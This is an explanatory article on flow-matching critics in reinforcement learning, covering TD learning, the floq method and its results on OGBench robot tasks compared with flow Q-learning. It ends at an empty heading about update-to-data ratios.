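# Flow-Matching Critics in Reinforcement Learning: What the Carnegie Mellon and Warsaw Study Found, and Why They Work

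## Critics, moving targets and flow matching

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns from rewards which actions to take. Many of its methods use a critic, a neural network that estimates how good an action is. In *What Does Flow Matching Bring To TD Learning?* (March 2026), Agrawalla, Nauman and Kumar, of Carnegie Mellon University and the University of Warsaw, reported that an unusual kind of critic roughly doubled the final performance achieved with ordinary critics on hard simulated robot tasks, and needed about a fifth of the interaction to reach it. This critic builds up its estimate in several small steps using flow matching, a technique other researchers had developed for generating images. It is not obvious why this helps, since a critic only has to produce one number, while an image generator has to produce many different images.

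### What a critic estimates

At each step, the learning program, usually called the agent, observes a state $s$ and chooses an action $a$. For a simulated four-legged robot in a maze, the state is a list of 29 numbers (position, joint angles, speeds) and the action is a list of 8, one for each joint. The environment then returns a reward $r$ and a next state $s'$. The agent's rule for choosing actions is its policy, written as a probability $\pi(a \mid s)$ because the choice may be random.

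What matters is the reward over the long run. The return is the sum of all rewards from some point on, with later rewards shrunk by a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1:

$$Z = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$$

The same action can lead to different returns because the policy and the environment may both be random. The Q-value $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the expected (average) return if the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$ and then follows the policy $\pi$.

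Suppose the robot receives −1 for every step until it reaches the goal, where the episode ends, and $\gamma$ is 0.99. An action that starts a ten-step route then has a Q-value of about −9.6, one that starts a hundred-step route about −63.4, and one after which the robot never arrives −100. With these values, the agent could simply pick the action with the highest one. It does not have them, so it trains a critic to estimate them. An ordinary critic, which Agrawalla and colleagues call monolithic, computes its estimate from the state and action in one forward pass.

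### Targets that move

The most direct way to train a critic is Monte Carlo regression, which sums the discounted rewards from each action to the end of its recorded episode and fits the network to those sums. These targets never change, so the fitting is an ordinary supervised problem. But they measure the returns of the policy that collected the data, and a critic for a better policy may need to predict returns that no recorded episode achieved.

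Temporal-difference (TD) learning gets round this with an identity called the Bellman equation: the value of an action equals the immediate reward plus the discounted value of what the policy does next. Training needs only single transitions, each consisting of a state, an action, a reward and the next state. It minimises the squared gap between the two sides of the equation:

$$L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\big(r + \gamma\, Q_{\bar\theta}(s',a') - Q_\theta(s,a)\big)^2\Big], \qquad a' \sim \pi(\cdot \mid s')$$

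Here $\theta$ stands for the critic's weights and $a'$ for an action that the current policy proposes in the next state. The sum $r + \gamma Q_{\bar\theta}(s',a')$ is the TD target. It includes one of the critic's own estimates, so the critic learns partly from itself, which is called bootstrapping. Bootstrapping is very useful because it lets the critic join the first half of one recorded route to the second half of another and estimate the value of a path that nobody took.

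The bar over $\theta$ denotes the weights of the target network, a separate, older copy of the critic that practitioners use to compute the target. If the same weights produced both the prediction and the target, every update would shift both, and the estimates could diverge. In *floq* (2025), which introduced the flow-matching critic that the March paper examines, Agrawalla, Nauman and colleagues update the target network as a slow moving average of the main network.

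The delay slows the target's movement but doesn't stop it. In the maze example, if the critic starts at about zero everywhere, an action a hundred steps from the goal has a first target of −1. Once the critic has fitted that and the target network has caught up, the target becomes −1 + 0.99 × (−1) = −1.99, then −2.97, and it keeps falling for about a hundred rounds until it settles at −63.4. It takes that long because information about where the goal lies travels back only one step per round. The target moves like this even under a fixed policy. In practice, the policy trains alongside the critic, towards actions that the critic rates highly, so $a'$ keeps changing too, which also moves the target.

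SARSA, named after the sequence state, action, reward, state, action, takes $a'$ from the dataset, using the action that came next in the recorded episode. Changes in the policy therefore don't move its targets, though it still bootstraps. Textbooks classify SARSA as a TD method, but Agrawalla and colleagues reserve the name TD learning for the version in which the current policy supplies $a'$. They use SARSA and Monte Carlo regression as comparison cases with steadier targets.

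| Method | Target for $Q(s,a)$ | Behaviour it values | What moves the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo | the recorded return | that of the data collector | nothing |
| SARSA | $r + \gamma Q_{\bar\theta}(s',a')$, with $a'$ from the dataset | that of the data collector | the target network, until it settles |
| TD learning | $r + \gamma Q_{\bar\theta}(s',a')$, with $a'$ from the current policy | that of the current policy | the target network and the policy |

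### Where the data come from

In offline reinforcement learning, the agent learns from a fixed dataset and never acts during training. The policy may propose an action unlike any in the dataset, and the TD target then relies on a value the critic can only extrapolate. Because the policy is trained to choose actions with high estimates, it tends to choose those the critic overestimates, and bootstrapping passes the error on to earlier states. *A Survey of Flow Matching in Reinforcement Learning* (Nahim, Khan and Ju, 2026) describes this drift away from the data as the central challenge of the offline setting. Many offline methods respond by penalising policies that stray from the recorded behaviour.

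Online fine-tuning begins with such an offline phase, then lets the agent act and adds its new experience to the old data. In the floq paper, for instance, Agrawalla and colleagues trained for one million steps offline and then two million online.

An agent can also skip the offline phase and act from the start, with the old dataset already in its replay buffer, the store of past transitions used for training. RLPD, a widely used recipe of this kind, draws half of each training batch from the old data and half from the new. Ball, Smith and colleagues introduced it in *Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning with Offline Data* (2023). They also ran it on old data alone, and concluded from the result that "RLPD is not an offline method". The doubled performance and the fivefold saving in the March paper come from this online setting, while most of its experiments on why flow-matching critics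 work are offline.

### Why heavy reuse is tempting and why it fails

In online training, the update-to-data (UTD) ratio sets how many gradient updates the agent makes for each step it takes in the environment. Agrawalla and colleagues tried ratios as high as 128, which means 128 updates before the agent acts again. High ratios are attractive when experience is harder to get than computation. A physical robot, for example, needs real time for every step and wears out its joints, while extra updates need only a processor. If the agent learned more from each step, it would need fewer steps, which researchers call better sample efficiency.

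The extra updates often make things worse, partly because of overestimation. An agent that acts in its environment can correct inflated estimates, because the policy tries the overrated action, the outcome is worse than predicted, and the new transition pulls the estimate down. At a high UTD ratio, the critic goes through many updates between these corrections, so the error has more time to spread through the targets.

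Heavy reuse can also make the network itself less able to learn. *AltNet* (2025) defines a network as having lost plasticity if its performance no longer improves as effectively as that of a freshly initialised network. The training procedure seems to encourage this loss. As *The Rank and Gradient Lost in Non-stationarity* (2026) stresses, each round of fitting starts from the weights at which the previous round ended, so a critic can be fitted to hundreds of successive targets without ever being reinitialised. The damage appears in the network's features, the outputs of its hidden layers. The features of different inputs can collapse onto a few directions, their magnitudes can explode, and some units can go dead, which means they output zero for every input and stop learning.

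Researchers do not agree on what causes plasticity loss. *AltNet* calls the cause unknown. *The Rank and Gradient Lost in Non-stationarity* derives two causal mechanisms from theory, but half a year later *Bridging Exploration and Loss of Plasticity in On-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (Grieco, D'Elia and colleagues, 2026) still said that nobody had clearly identified the mechanisms. That paper studies methods that learn only from fresh data collected by the current policy, so its conclusion may not apply fully to critics that reuse old data. Plasticity is also hard to measure, and *AltNet* uses performance as a proxy because it lacks a direct measure. Explaining flow-matching critics by plasticity therefore relies on a property that researchers recognise mainly through its effects.

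### Flow matching in its original use

Flow matching comes from a different problem, that of generating new images that could pass for members of a given collection of real ones. A colour image of 64 by 64 pixels is a list of 12,288 numbers, and hardly any such list looks like a photograph. Flow matching starts from a list of random numbers and changes it gradually until it becomes an image. The network learns a velocity field $v_\theta(x,t)$, which gives the direction and speed at which each number in a half-finished list $x$ should change at time $t$, where 0 means pure noise and 1 a finished image.

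To train it, one draws an image $x_1$ from the collection, a list of noise $x_0$, and a random time $t$, and mixes the two lists in proportion:

$$x_t = (1-t)\,x_0 + t\,x_1$$

This mixture is the interpolant. It lies on the straight line from the noise to the image, and a point that covers that line in one unit of time moves at the constant velocity $x_1 - x_0$. The network receives $x_t$ and $t$ and learns to predict this velocity by minimising

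$$\mathbb{E}\,\big\| v_\theta(x_t,t) - (x_1 - x_0) \big\|^2 .$$

So training is plain regression on random points along random lines, and it never requires running the generator. Nahim and colleagues consider this one of the method's key advantages.

The network cannot get every prediction right, because a given $x_t$ can lie on many lines, each leading to a different image. The prediction that minimises the squared error is the average of their velocities. Nahim and colleagues cite a 2023 proof by Yaron Lipman and colleagues that a velocity field made of these averages still carries the noise onto the distribution of the images.

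Averaging the velocities can bend the paths, although every training line is straight. For example, if the data contains only −1 and +1, equally often, a noise sample at 0.5 could be heading to either one. At time 0 both destinations are equally likely, so the average velocity points towards their mean, zero, and the sample moves down. Later, interpolants on the positive side come mostly from lines that end at +1, so the velocity reverses and the sample finishes at +1.

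To generate an image, one draws fresh noise and follows the velocities numerically. The simplest procedure, the Euler method, divides the time from 0 to 1 into $K$ equal steps and repeats

$$x \leftarrow x + \tfrac{1}{K}\, v_\theta\big(x, \tfrac{k}{K}\big), \qquad k = 0, 1, \dots, K-1.$$

Each repetition is one integration step, and its output becomes the input to the next. Diffusion models, an older family of image generators, learn to undo a random noising process and often need tens or hundreds of steps. Flow-matching paths tend to be nearly straight, and one to five steps are often enough, according to Nahim and colleagues.

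Reinforcement learning researchers have mostly used flow matching to build policies. If a robot can pass an obstacle on the left or on the right, a policy that puts a single bell curve over its actions will average the two and steer into the obstacle, whereas a flow-matching policy can keep both options. For a critic, there is only one Q-value for a given state and action, so there are no alternatives to preserve. Agrawalla and colleagues designed the flow-matching critic floq to learn only this value, the average return. It is easy to assume that such a critic learns the whole spread of returns, and even Nahim and colleagues describe floq that way.

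### OGBench and flow Q-learning

Nearly all the experiments in the March paper use simulated tasks from *OGBench* (Park, Frans and colleagues, 2024). In AntMaze a four-legged robot walks to a given spot in a maze, and in HumanoidMaze a humanoid with 21 degrees of freedom does the same. The mazes come in medium, large and giant sizes, and the longest tasks take at least about 1,000 steps for the four-legged robot and 3,000 for the humanoid. In AntSoccer the four-legged robot dribbles a ball to a target. In Cube a robot arm rearranges up to four blocks. In Puzzle the arm presses buttons on a grid until the grid shows the required pattern. Each press flips the colour of the button and its neighbours.

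Each environment comes with datasets of a million or more recorded transitions. In the standard maze datasets, a noisy controller walks to one random goal after another. In the manipulation datasets, a scripted arm moves random objects or presses random buttons. The recordings contain the skills a task needs, but they were not made to solve that task.

Park, Frans and colleagues built OGBench for agents that can reach any goal on request. The work on floq uses its single-task variants, which fix one goal and label the data with rewards for that goal. In maze tasks, the reward is −1 per step and 0 at the goal. In manipulation tasks, it is minus the number of unfinished subtasks. Both kinds of episode end on completion. Because the maze reward is the same everywhere except at the goal, the critic has to carry information about the goal back over hundreds or thousands of bootstrapped steps.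 This makes OGBench a demanding test of how well a critic handles moving targets, and it may favor methods that handle them well.

The score is the success rate, the percentage of test episodes in which the agent completes the task within the time limit. Finishing faster does not raise the score. The usual set has 50 tasks, five in each of ten environments, and *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Universal Horizon Models* (2026) still lists these as its standard tasks. The March paper's analysis uses only the default task of each environment it tests.

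The main baseline is flow Q-learning (FQL), from Park, Li and Levine (2025), in *Flow Q-Learning*. Its name can mislead, because the flow in FQL belongs to the policy. The critic is an ordinary monolithic network. FQL trains three components side by side:

- The critic learns with the TD loss given above.
- A flow policy learns by flow matching to imitate the actions in the dataset, turning noise into an action in ten Euler steps. Rewards play no part in its training.
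- A one-step policy turns the same noise into an action in a single pass. It learns to earn a high estimate from the critic while staying close to the flow policy's action, and this is the policy that acts in the environment.

If $a^\pi$ is the one-step policy's action and $\mu(s,z)$ the flow policy's action for the same noise $z$, the one-step policy minimises

$$\mathbb{E}\big[-Q(s,a^\pi) + \alpha\,\|a^\pi - \mu(s,z)\|^2\big].$$

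The coefficient $\alpha$ controls how closely the agent follows recorded behaviour, and it needs tuning for each environment. FQL uses a one-step policy because training the flow policy directly on the critic's estimates would require sending gradients back through all ten integration steps, which takes a lot of computation and is often unstable. Park, Li and Levine tested that alternative with the same architecture and code, and it reached 16% on AntSoccer, compared with 60% for FQL.

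FQL achieved the best or nearly the best result on most of the 73 tasks in its own paper, but it did poorly on some of the hard ones. Its success rate was 79% in the large AntMaze but 9% in the giant one, and 58% in the medium HumanoidMaze but 4% in the large one. ReBRAC, an older method with a bell-curve policy, did better in the giant AntMaze, at 26%. FQL is a useful baseline for floq because Agrawalla and colleagues built floq on top of it, keeping its way of training the policy and replacing the critic. A gap in success rate between the two is therefore likely due to the critic.

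## How a flow-matching critic computes a value

Agrawalla and colleagues, who published floq at ICLR in 2026, took their idea from language models and diffusion models. Both build their output in many small steps, and their training supervises every step as well as the finished result. An ordinary critic computes a value in one pass, so it has no intermediate steps to supervise. The floq critic starts from a random number and moves it towards the Q-value in several steps. It uses the same flow matching as image generators, but applies it to a single number instead of thousands of pixel values.

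### From noise to a Q-value

The network in floq is a velocity field $v_\theta(t, z \mid s, a)$. Its inputs are the state, the action, the current estimate $z$ and the time $t$. Its output is one number, the rate at which the estimate should change. Computing a Q-value takes three operations:

1. Draw a starting value $z$ from $\text{Unif}[l,u]$, which means that every number between $l$ and $u$ is equally likely.
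2. Apply the velocity field $K$ times, using the Euler update
$$z \leftarrow z + \tfrac{1}{K}\, v_\theta\big(\tfrac{k}{K},\, z \mid s,a\big), \qquad k = 0, 1, \dots, K-1.$$
3. Read out the final $z$ as the Q-value.

Agrawalla and colleagues use eight steps by default. Every step uses the same weights, so extra steps add computation but not parameters. In most environments, the velocity field is a plain network with four hidden layers of 512 units. For the Cube tasks, they use two hidden layers because training with four was unstable.

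The result is the starting value plus the average of $K$ velocities. Each velocity depends on the estimate that the previous steps produced. An ensemble also averages several predictions, but they come from separate networks that work independently.

The result also depends somewhat on the starting value. A perfect floq critic would map every number between $l$ and $u$ to the same Q-value, but a real one doesn't, so Agrawalla and colleagues average over several starting values when they compute a target.

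### The target and the loss

Training begins as in ordinary TD learning. For a recorded transition, the current policy proposes an action $a'$ in the next state $s'$. The target network, a slowly updated copy of the velocity field, then carries $m$ fresh noise samples $z'_1, \dots, z'_m$ through all $K$ steps. If $\psi_{\bar\theta}(z' \mid s',a')$ denotes the value at which a sample arrives, the TD target is

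$$y = r + \gamma\, \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} \psi_{\bar\theta}(z'_j \mid s', a'),$$

with $m = 8$ in all the floq experiments. This is an expected-value backup, since it reduces the samples to one number. Some other flow-matching critics keep the samples apart, in order to learn the whole distribution of returns.

The next task is to teach the velocity field to reach $y$. Training draws a new starting value $z$ from $\text{Unif}[l,u]$ and a random time $t$ between 0 and 1, and forms the interpolant

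$$z(t) = (1-t)\,z + t\,y.$$

The network receives $z(t)$ and $t$, and learns the velocity of the straight line from $z$ to $y$ by minimising

$$L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\big(v_\theta(t, z(t) \mid s,a) - (y - z)\big)^2\Big].$$

Dense velocity supervision means that the training points cover the whole path from the noise to the target, because $t$ takes all values between 0 and 1. In the March paper, Agrawalla and colleagues print the interpolant's two weights swapped, which would put the value at time 0 and the noise at time 1. This is presumably a misprint, because their integration starts from noise at time 0.

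Suppose the reward is −1, the discount factor is 0.99, and the mean value in the next state is −80. The target is then −1 + 0.99 × (−80) = −80.2. If the starting value is −0.2, the line to the target has a velocity of −80. At time 0.5 the interpolant is −40.2, and the network learns to output −80 there. With $K = 4$ steps, the trained network changes the estimate by a quarter of −80, or −20, at each step, taking it from −0.2 through −20.2, −40.2 and −60.2 to −80.2.

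A starting value of −8 has less far to go. Its velocity is −72.2, and it passes −26.05, −44.1 and −62.15 before it too arrives at −80.2. At the halfway time, then, the right output is −80 if the current estimate is −40.2, and −72.2 if it is −44.1. For a fixed target the general rule is

$$v^*(t,z) = \frac{y - z}{1-t},$$

the remaining distance divided by the remaining time. An image generator has to average over the many lines that cross at a point, but here only one line passes through each point, so there is nothing to average.

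### Why a naive version collapses

When Agrawalla and colleagues first tried this method, it worked no better than a monolithic critic. They found that the network was not using the interpolant in any meaningful way.

This can easily happen. Suppose the starting values range from −10 to 0, the target is again −80.2, and the network outputs a velocity of −75.2 regardless of the estimate and the time. From −0.2 it arrives at −75.4, and from −8 at −83.2. Individual results are wrong by up to 5, but their average over all starting values is exactly −80.2. Since the TD target uses an average, these errors largely cancel. Such a network is effectively a monolithic critic, because its output depends only on the state and the action.

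The loss penalises this shortcut, but not by much. The remaining squared error equals the variance of the noise, $(u-l)^2/12$, which is about 8 for an interval of width 10 and only 0.08 for an interval of width 1. With a narrow interval, the network can bring the loss almost to zero without using $z$.

Predicting a velocity also matters. If the network instead predicted $y$ directly at every interpolant, the correct output would be the same at every point on every line, and $z$ would be useless. In the March paper, Agrawalla and colleagues tested this variant, keeping the integration and the supervision throughout the flow. The network learned to ignore the interpolant and fitted the target separately at each step, and success rates fell to about those of a monolithic critic.

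### Three remedies

The floq paper contains three design choices meant to make the network use $z$ and $t$. One concerns the noise interval. Agrawalla and colleagues express its width as a fraction $\kappa$ of the range of possible Q-values:

$$\kappa = \frac{u-l}{Q_{\max}-Q_{\min}}.$$

In the maze example, Q-values lie between −100 and 0, so the default $\kappa = 0.1$ gives a width of 10. The upper end $u$ is set to $Q_{\max}$, which is 0 in most tasks, because the estimates of a newly initialised network start near zero and grow from there. The interval is meant to overlap the targets. If it were far from them, every velocity would be large and point the same way, and the exact value of $z$ would again matter little. With the default width, the interval overlaps the targets early in training, but a later target of −80.2 is far below the interval's lower end of −10.

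Agrawalla and colleagues varied the width and found that success usually peaked at intermediate values. They recommend starting with a $\kappa$ of 0.1 or 0.25. When they chose between these two for each environment, 0.1 was better everywhere except in the 4×4 Puzzle, where widening the interval to 0.25 raised the average success rate from 21% to 28%. This is weak evidence for the exact setting, because each task had three runs and the spread was five or six points.

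Another remedy changes how the estimate enters the network. Every TD critic has to cope with moving targets. In floq the interpolants move with them, and these are inputs to the network. Feeding in ever larger numbers can produce very large gradients and upset the whole network. Agrawalla and colleagues therefore convert the estimate into a histogram. They divide the expected range of Q-values into bins, place a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$ at the current estimate, and feed the network the share of the curve that falls into each bin. For a bin with centre $c_i$ and width $w$, that share is

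$$p_i = \Phi\Big(\frac{c_i + w/2 - z}{\sigma}\Big) - \Phi\Big(\frac{c_i - w/2 - z}{\sigma}\Big),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard bell curve. Each input now lies between 0 and 1, however large the estimate becomes.

This encoding, HL-Gauss, came into reinforcement learning as a way to represent the critic's training target. *Stop Regressing* (Farebrother, Orbay and colleagues, 2024) trains a critic by classification to predict a histogram, and uses the histogram's mean as the Q-value. In floq the histogram is only an input, and the output remains a single number trained with a squared error. Farebrother and colleagues set $\sigma$ to 0.75 bin widths, which spreads the curve over about six bins, while Agrawalla and colleagues chose a $\sigma$ wide enough to reach about 80% of the bins at the start of training. A broad curve keeps most of the inputs active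 as the estimates drift, whereas a narrow one would keep moving into bins that had rarely been active before.

In their tests, the histogram did better than either the raw number or a rescaled one on two tasks that they present as representative of those where the encoding matters. Rescaling helped on some tasks. Among histograms, a larger $\sigma$ (a wider histogram) was consistently better, and the default of 16 did better than 1, 2, 4 or 8.

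The last remedy changes how the network receives the time $t$. As a plain input, $t$ is one number between 0 and 1 among dozens of others, and a network can easily fit the targets without using it. Agrawalla and colleagues replace it with a Fourier encoding, 64 numbers built from waves of different frequencies evaluated at $t$. The network then receives clearly different inputs at successive integration steps, which makes it easier to learn a different velocity for each. Going back to the plain number significantly lowered performance on several tasks.

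These ablations (experiments that remove or change one component at a time) show that the choices matter for success but provide less evidence about why. Agrawalla and colleagues did not report how strongly each network's output depended on $z$, and a histogram might help simply because it keeps the inputs small. The choice of noise interval has carried over to at least one later critic. In *Quantile-Coupled Flow Matching for Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, Groom, Darvariu and colleagues (2026) train a critic to learn the distribution of returns and include an option to rescale the starting noise to a chosen interval.

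### Why curved paths might help

In image generation, researchers generally want straight paths because they need fewer steps. If the path is straight and the speed constant, one Euler step lands exactly on the end point. Liu, Gong and Liu (2022) call such a flow "effectively a one-step model" in *Flow Straight and Fast* and develop a procedure for straightening paths.

Agrawalla and colleagues see straight paths as a drawback for a critic. They argue that a floq critic with straight paths has no more capacity than a monolithic one, where capacity means the complexity of the functions a network can represent. The critic gains capacity only when the paths curve slightly, because the network then has to produce different velocities at different points and combine them into the right value.

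If the four velocities in the earlier example were −100, −88, −70 and −62, the estimate would start at −0.2 and pass −25.2, −47.2 and −64.7 before ending at −80.2. It runs ahead of the straight line at first and then slows down. A single full step from the start would have ended at −100.2. The later steps change the result by 20, so the network doesn't have to produce the whole answer in one application.

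When a path is straight, the steps after the first add nothing, but the network may still use $z$ and $t$. The ideal rule $(y-z)/(1-t)$ uses both and produces straight paths. For a fixed target, the floq loss therefore favours straight paths, so any curvature has to come from elsewhere. One likely source is the target, which moves during training and varies with the randomly drawn $a'$. Averaging over noise samples doesn't remove that variation. Another likely source is the network, which can only approximate the ideal rule.

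The paths do curve in practice. Agrawalla and colleagues measured how quickly the velocity changes over time in the medium HumanoidMaze and found that wider noise intervals produced more curved paths. On a Cube task with two blocks, they found that the estimates at successive steps consistently deviated from a straight line, often overshooting early and coming back later. The March paper develops this pattern into an explanation based on error correction.

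They conclude that some curvature is necessary, and that too much makes the Euler steps inaccurate. The second claim is ordinary numerical analysis. The first is harder to establish from their experiment, because they changed curvature by changing the noise interval. A wider interval also gives the network more varied inputs and penalizes the collapse described above more heavily. Either effect could raise performance even if curvature contributed nothing.

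### Training the policy

To learn from the critic, the policy needs the gradient of the Q-value with respect to the action. In floq, that gradient would have to pass back through all $K$ applications of the velocity field. Park and colleagues gave FQL a one-step policy to avoid the same difficulty, and Agrawalla and colleagues apply the same solution, called distillation, to the critic.

The distilled critic is an ordinary network with three hidden layers of 512 units. It takes the state and the action, without any noise, and learns to reproduce the results of the flow-matching critic by minimising

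$$\mathbb{E}_{z}\Big[\big(Q^{\text{distill}}(s,a) - Q^{\text{flow}}(s,a,z)\big)^2\Big].$$

For the same state and action, the flow-matching critic gives slightly different values depending on $z$, and the best single prediction is their mean. The one-step policy then trains as in FQL, except that the values it maximizes come from the distilled critic. The TD targets still come from the flow-matching critic.

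Agrawalla and colleagues also tried using fewer integration steps to compute the values for the policy update, while keeping eight steps for the TD targets. This changed performance relatively little. Performance was much more sensitive to the number of steps used for the targets, so integration seems to help mainly through the targets.

Although the policy in this arrangement learns from a monolithic network, floq still does better than FQL. A monolithic network can therefore represent values good enough to train a better policy, at least when another network provides its training targets. This makes it more likely that floq helps because ordinary critics have trouble learning the right values from targets that depend on their own estimates, and less likely that it helps because they lack capacity.

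### Where the computation goes

Only part of floq's training has the advantage that Nahim and colleagues see in flow matching, which is training without running the generator. Fitting the velocity field takes little compute because each transition supplies one interpolant, which requires one velocity evaluation and one gradient computation. Computing the target takes more. Each noise sample needs $K$ evaluations of the target network, so eight samples and eight steps require 64 evaluations for a single target, where FQL needs one. Training the distilled critic takes another eight. None of these additional evaluations requires a gradient, so each takes less compute than a training step.

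A graphics processor can handle the eight noise samples side by side, but the eight steps have to run one after another. In practice the slowdown is far smaller than the count suggests. Agrawalla and colleagues recorded how long two million training steps took, here converted to hours:

| Environment | FQL | floq, $K=4$ | floq, $K=8$ | floq, $K=16$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanoidMaze, large | 3.9 | 9.7 | 13.9 | 21.9 |
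| HumanoidMaze, medium | 3.3 | 6.4 | 8.3 | 13.1 |
| Cube, two blocks | 2.8 | 4.7 | 5.3 | 7.2 |
| AntMaze, giant | 2.8 | 8.3 | 12.5 | 20.6 |

With the default eight steps, floq took between 1.9 and 4.5 times as long as FQL. The difference was smallest on the Cube task, where the velocity field has only two hidden layers. An agent that reaches a given success rate in fewer environment steps may therefore still use more processor time. The extra computation is limited to training, because the trained agent acts with the one-step policy and doesn't run the flow-matching critic.

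## Where the doubling and the fivefold saving were measured

In the floq paper, Agrawalla and colleagues compared floq with FQL in offline training and online fine-tuning. In the March paper, they added online training with heavy data reuse.

### Offline scores

Agrawalla and colleagues ran the offline comparison on all 50 standard OGBench tasks, with three random seeds per task. They trained floq for two million steps. Because the published FQL scores came from one million steps, they also trained FQL for two million, which raised its average success rate only from 46% to 47%. Floq averaged 56% with the same settings in every environment and 59% with the best settings for each.

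The floq paper's headline improvement of nearly 1.8 times comes from the five environments that Agrawalla and colleagues class as hard because FQL succeeds in them less than half the time. The average success rate there rose from 21% to 38% with the best settings, and to 34% with the default settings, a factor of 1.6. Over all ten environments, even the best settings give a factor of only about 1.25, partly because FQL already does well in several of the others, leaving little room for improvement.

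The table lists percentage success rates after two million steps, with floq at its best settings. An asterisk marks the hard environments. Scene is another manipulation environment, in which the robot arm handles objects such as a drawer and a window.

| Environment | FQL, five tasks | floq, five tasks | FQL, default task | floq, default task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AntMaze, large | 83 | 91 | 85 | 94 |
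| AntMaze, giant* | 27 | 51 | 11 | 86 |
| HumanoidMaze, medium | 69 | 82 | 58 | 98 |
| HumanoidMaze, large* | 16 | 28 | 14 | 52 |
| AntSoccer | 61 | 65 | 49 | 49 |
| Cube, one block | 94 | 98 | 95 | 99 |
| Cube, two blocks* | 25 | 47 | 29 | 72 |
| Scene | 57 | 58 | 78 | 83 |
| Puzzle, 3×3* | 29 | 37 | 14 | 17 |
| Puzzle, 4×4* | 9 | 28 | 5 | 19 |
| Average | 47 | 59 | 44 | 67 |

The default task is the one on which researchers tune a method's settings before running it on the other four. Floq gained about 23 percentage points over FQL on the ten default tasks, but only about 8 on the remaining forty. Tuning the number of integration steps and the noise interval can't explain most of this difference, because the pattern is much the same with floq's default settings. Agrawalla and colleagues may have developed the method mainly on the default tasks, or these tasks may leave more room for improvement,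 since both methods score close to 0% or 100% on many of the others. The difference matters for the March paper because it uses only default tasks.

The comparison seems fair to FQL in other respects. Both methods trained with larger batches in the giant AntMaze and the large HumanoidMaze, which helped. FQL reached 22% in the giant AntMaze after one million steps, compared with 9% in its own paper. Agrawalla and colleagues also computed confidence intervals for the mean, the median and the interquartile mean (the mean of the middle half of the scores), and the two methods' intervals didn't overlap for any of the three.

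Results on single tasks are much noisier. In the giant AntMaze, floq raised success from 22% to 84% on one task but lowered it from 31% to 17% on another. On one task with two blocks, FQL succeeded 63% of the time and floq 50%. With three runs per task, it is hard to know which of these differences would persist with more runs.

Work on better policies had not produced a comparable gain on these tasks. DSRL starts from a diffusion policy that imitates the data and uses reinforcement learning to choose that policy's input noise. It averaged 38% on the ten default tasks, below FQL, but beat both methods in the 4×4 Puzzle, with 37%.

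### Fine-tuning after offline training

Agrawalla and colleagues ran the fine-tuning comparison on the ten default tasks, again with three seeds. The online phase lasted two million steps, apparently with one update per environment step. They report the results as learning curves, without a table of final scores.

On every task, floq matched or outperformed FQL. The paper highlights four tasks: medium and large HumanoidMaze, AntSoccer and giant AntMaze. On these, floq started the online phase with a better policy, improved faster and finished with better performance.

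The better start makes the faster improvement harder to interpret. An agent that already reaches the goal fairly often collects more useful data than one that rarely does, so floq could improve faster online even if its critic were no better at learning from new experience.

The two methods also did best with different values of $\alpha$, the coefficient that controls how closely the policy follows recorded behaviour. The best value in the medium HumanoidMaze was 80 for FQL and 30 for floq, and in the large one it was 40 for FQL and 20 for floq. FQL apparently needed to stay closer to the data on these tasks.

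### Adapting RLPD

The March experiment builds on RLPD, so it has no separate offline phase. Agrawalla and colleagues made four changes to RLPD, which they applied to floq and to the monolithic baseline alike:

- They replaced the bell-curve policy with a flow policy trained as in FQL, because agents needed one to make any real progress on OGBench.
- They added FQL's penalty for straying from recorded behaviour. This proved necessary with flow policies, although bell-curve policies can do without it.
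- They dropped the half-and-half split between old and new data and drew from a single replay buffer without fixed proportions.
- They left out the large ensemble of critics, whose purpose is to prevent overestimation, because they saw no significant overestimation even at high UTD ratios.

These changes substantially improved both agents, so the baseline is stronger on these tasks than the original RLPD would have been, but it is also a different algorithm. The fivefold saving is relative to this modified RLPD with FQL's monolithic critic.

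Overestimation is one of the usual explanations for failure at high UTD ratios. If it was small here, something else probably limited the monolithic critic, possibly loss of plasticity. The ensemble might still have helped the baseline in other ways, since ensembles of FQL critics did modestly better than single ones in the offline tests.

Without the half-and-half split, old data dominates the training. The OGBench datasets contain a million or more transitions, and the experiment adds at most 200,000. If batches are drawn uniformly from the buffer, new experience makes up no more than about a sixth of a batch, even at the end. By contrast, *GoldenStart* (2026), which describes another method for training flow policies, keeps the half-and-half split for online training on the Puzzle tasks.

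Agrawalla and colleagues tuned $\alpha$ the same way for both critics, trying evenly spaced values up to 20 above or below the best offline value. They kept the other settings from the fine-tuning experiment. This procedure is fair, but it may have put FQL at a disadvantage in the medium HumanoidMaze. The best offline value there was 30 for both methods, so the search covered 10 to 50. In the fine-tuning experiment, FQL had done best at 80, outside that range, while floq had done best at 30, in the middle of it. It is unclear how much this matters, because the best value may well be different without an offline phase.

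### What the two figures measure

The experiment covers the default tasks of four environments: medium HumanoidMaze, large HumanoidMaze, AntSoccer and giant AntMaze. The floq paper highlights the same four for fine-tuning. All four involve walking robots, so the result doesn't cover the manipulation tasks.

The twofold figure comes from comparing success rates after 200,000 environment steps. Agrawalla and colleagues call this final performance, but 200,000 steps is only a tenth of the online phase in their fine-tuning experiment. An agent that is behind at this point might still catch up.

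The fivefold figure compares sample efficiency, which the study measures as the number of environment steps an agent needs to reach 75% of the best final performance. The study caps this number at 100,000, so an agent that needs more steps, or never reaches that level, counts as needing 100,000.

They don't specify whether "best" means the best result of either critic or each critic's own best. If both critics have to reach the same threshold, the doubling and the fivefold saving are closely linked. Suppose floq ends at 80% and FQL at 40%, which puts the threshold at 60%. Unless FQL reaches 60% earlier in training and then falls back, it never meets the threshold and is recorded at 100,000 steps. If floq reaches 60% after 20,000 steps, it counts as five times as efficient.

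In this example, the fivefold saving reflects how quickly floq learned, but little of how slowly FQL did. FQL would need more steps than the 100,000-step cap, so the factor of five could be an underestimate on some tasks. But it isn't a second, independent confirmation that floq is better.

The factors also vary between versions of the work. *What Flow-Matching Brings to TD Learning?*, a workshop version by Agrawalla, Nauman and Kumar, reports in its abstract a gain of more than twofold in performance and fivefold to tenfold in sample efficiency. The March paper gives lower figures, "roughly" twofold and fivefold, for many but not all of the tasks.

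### Results at different UTD ratios

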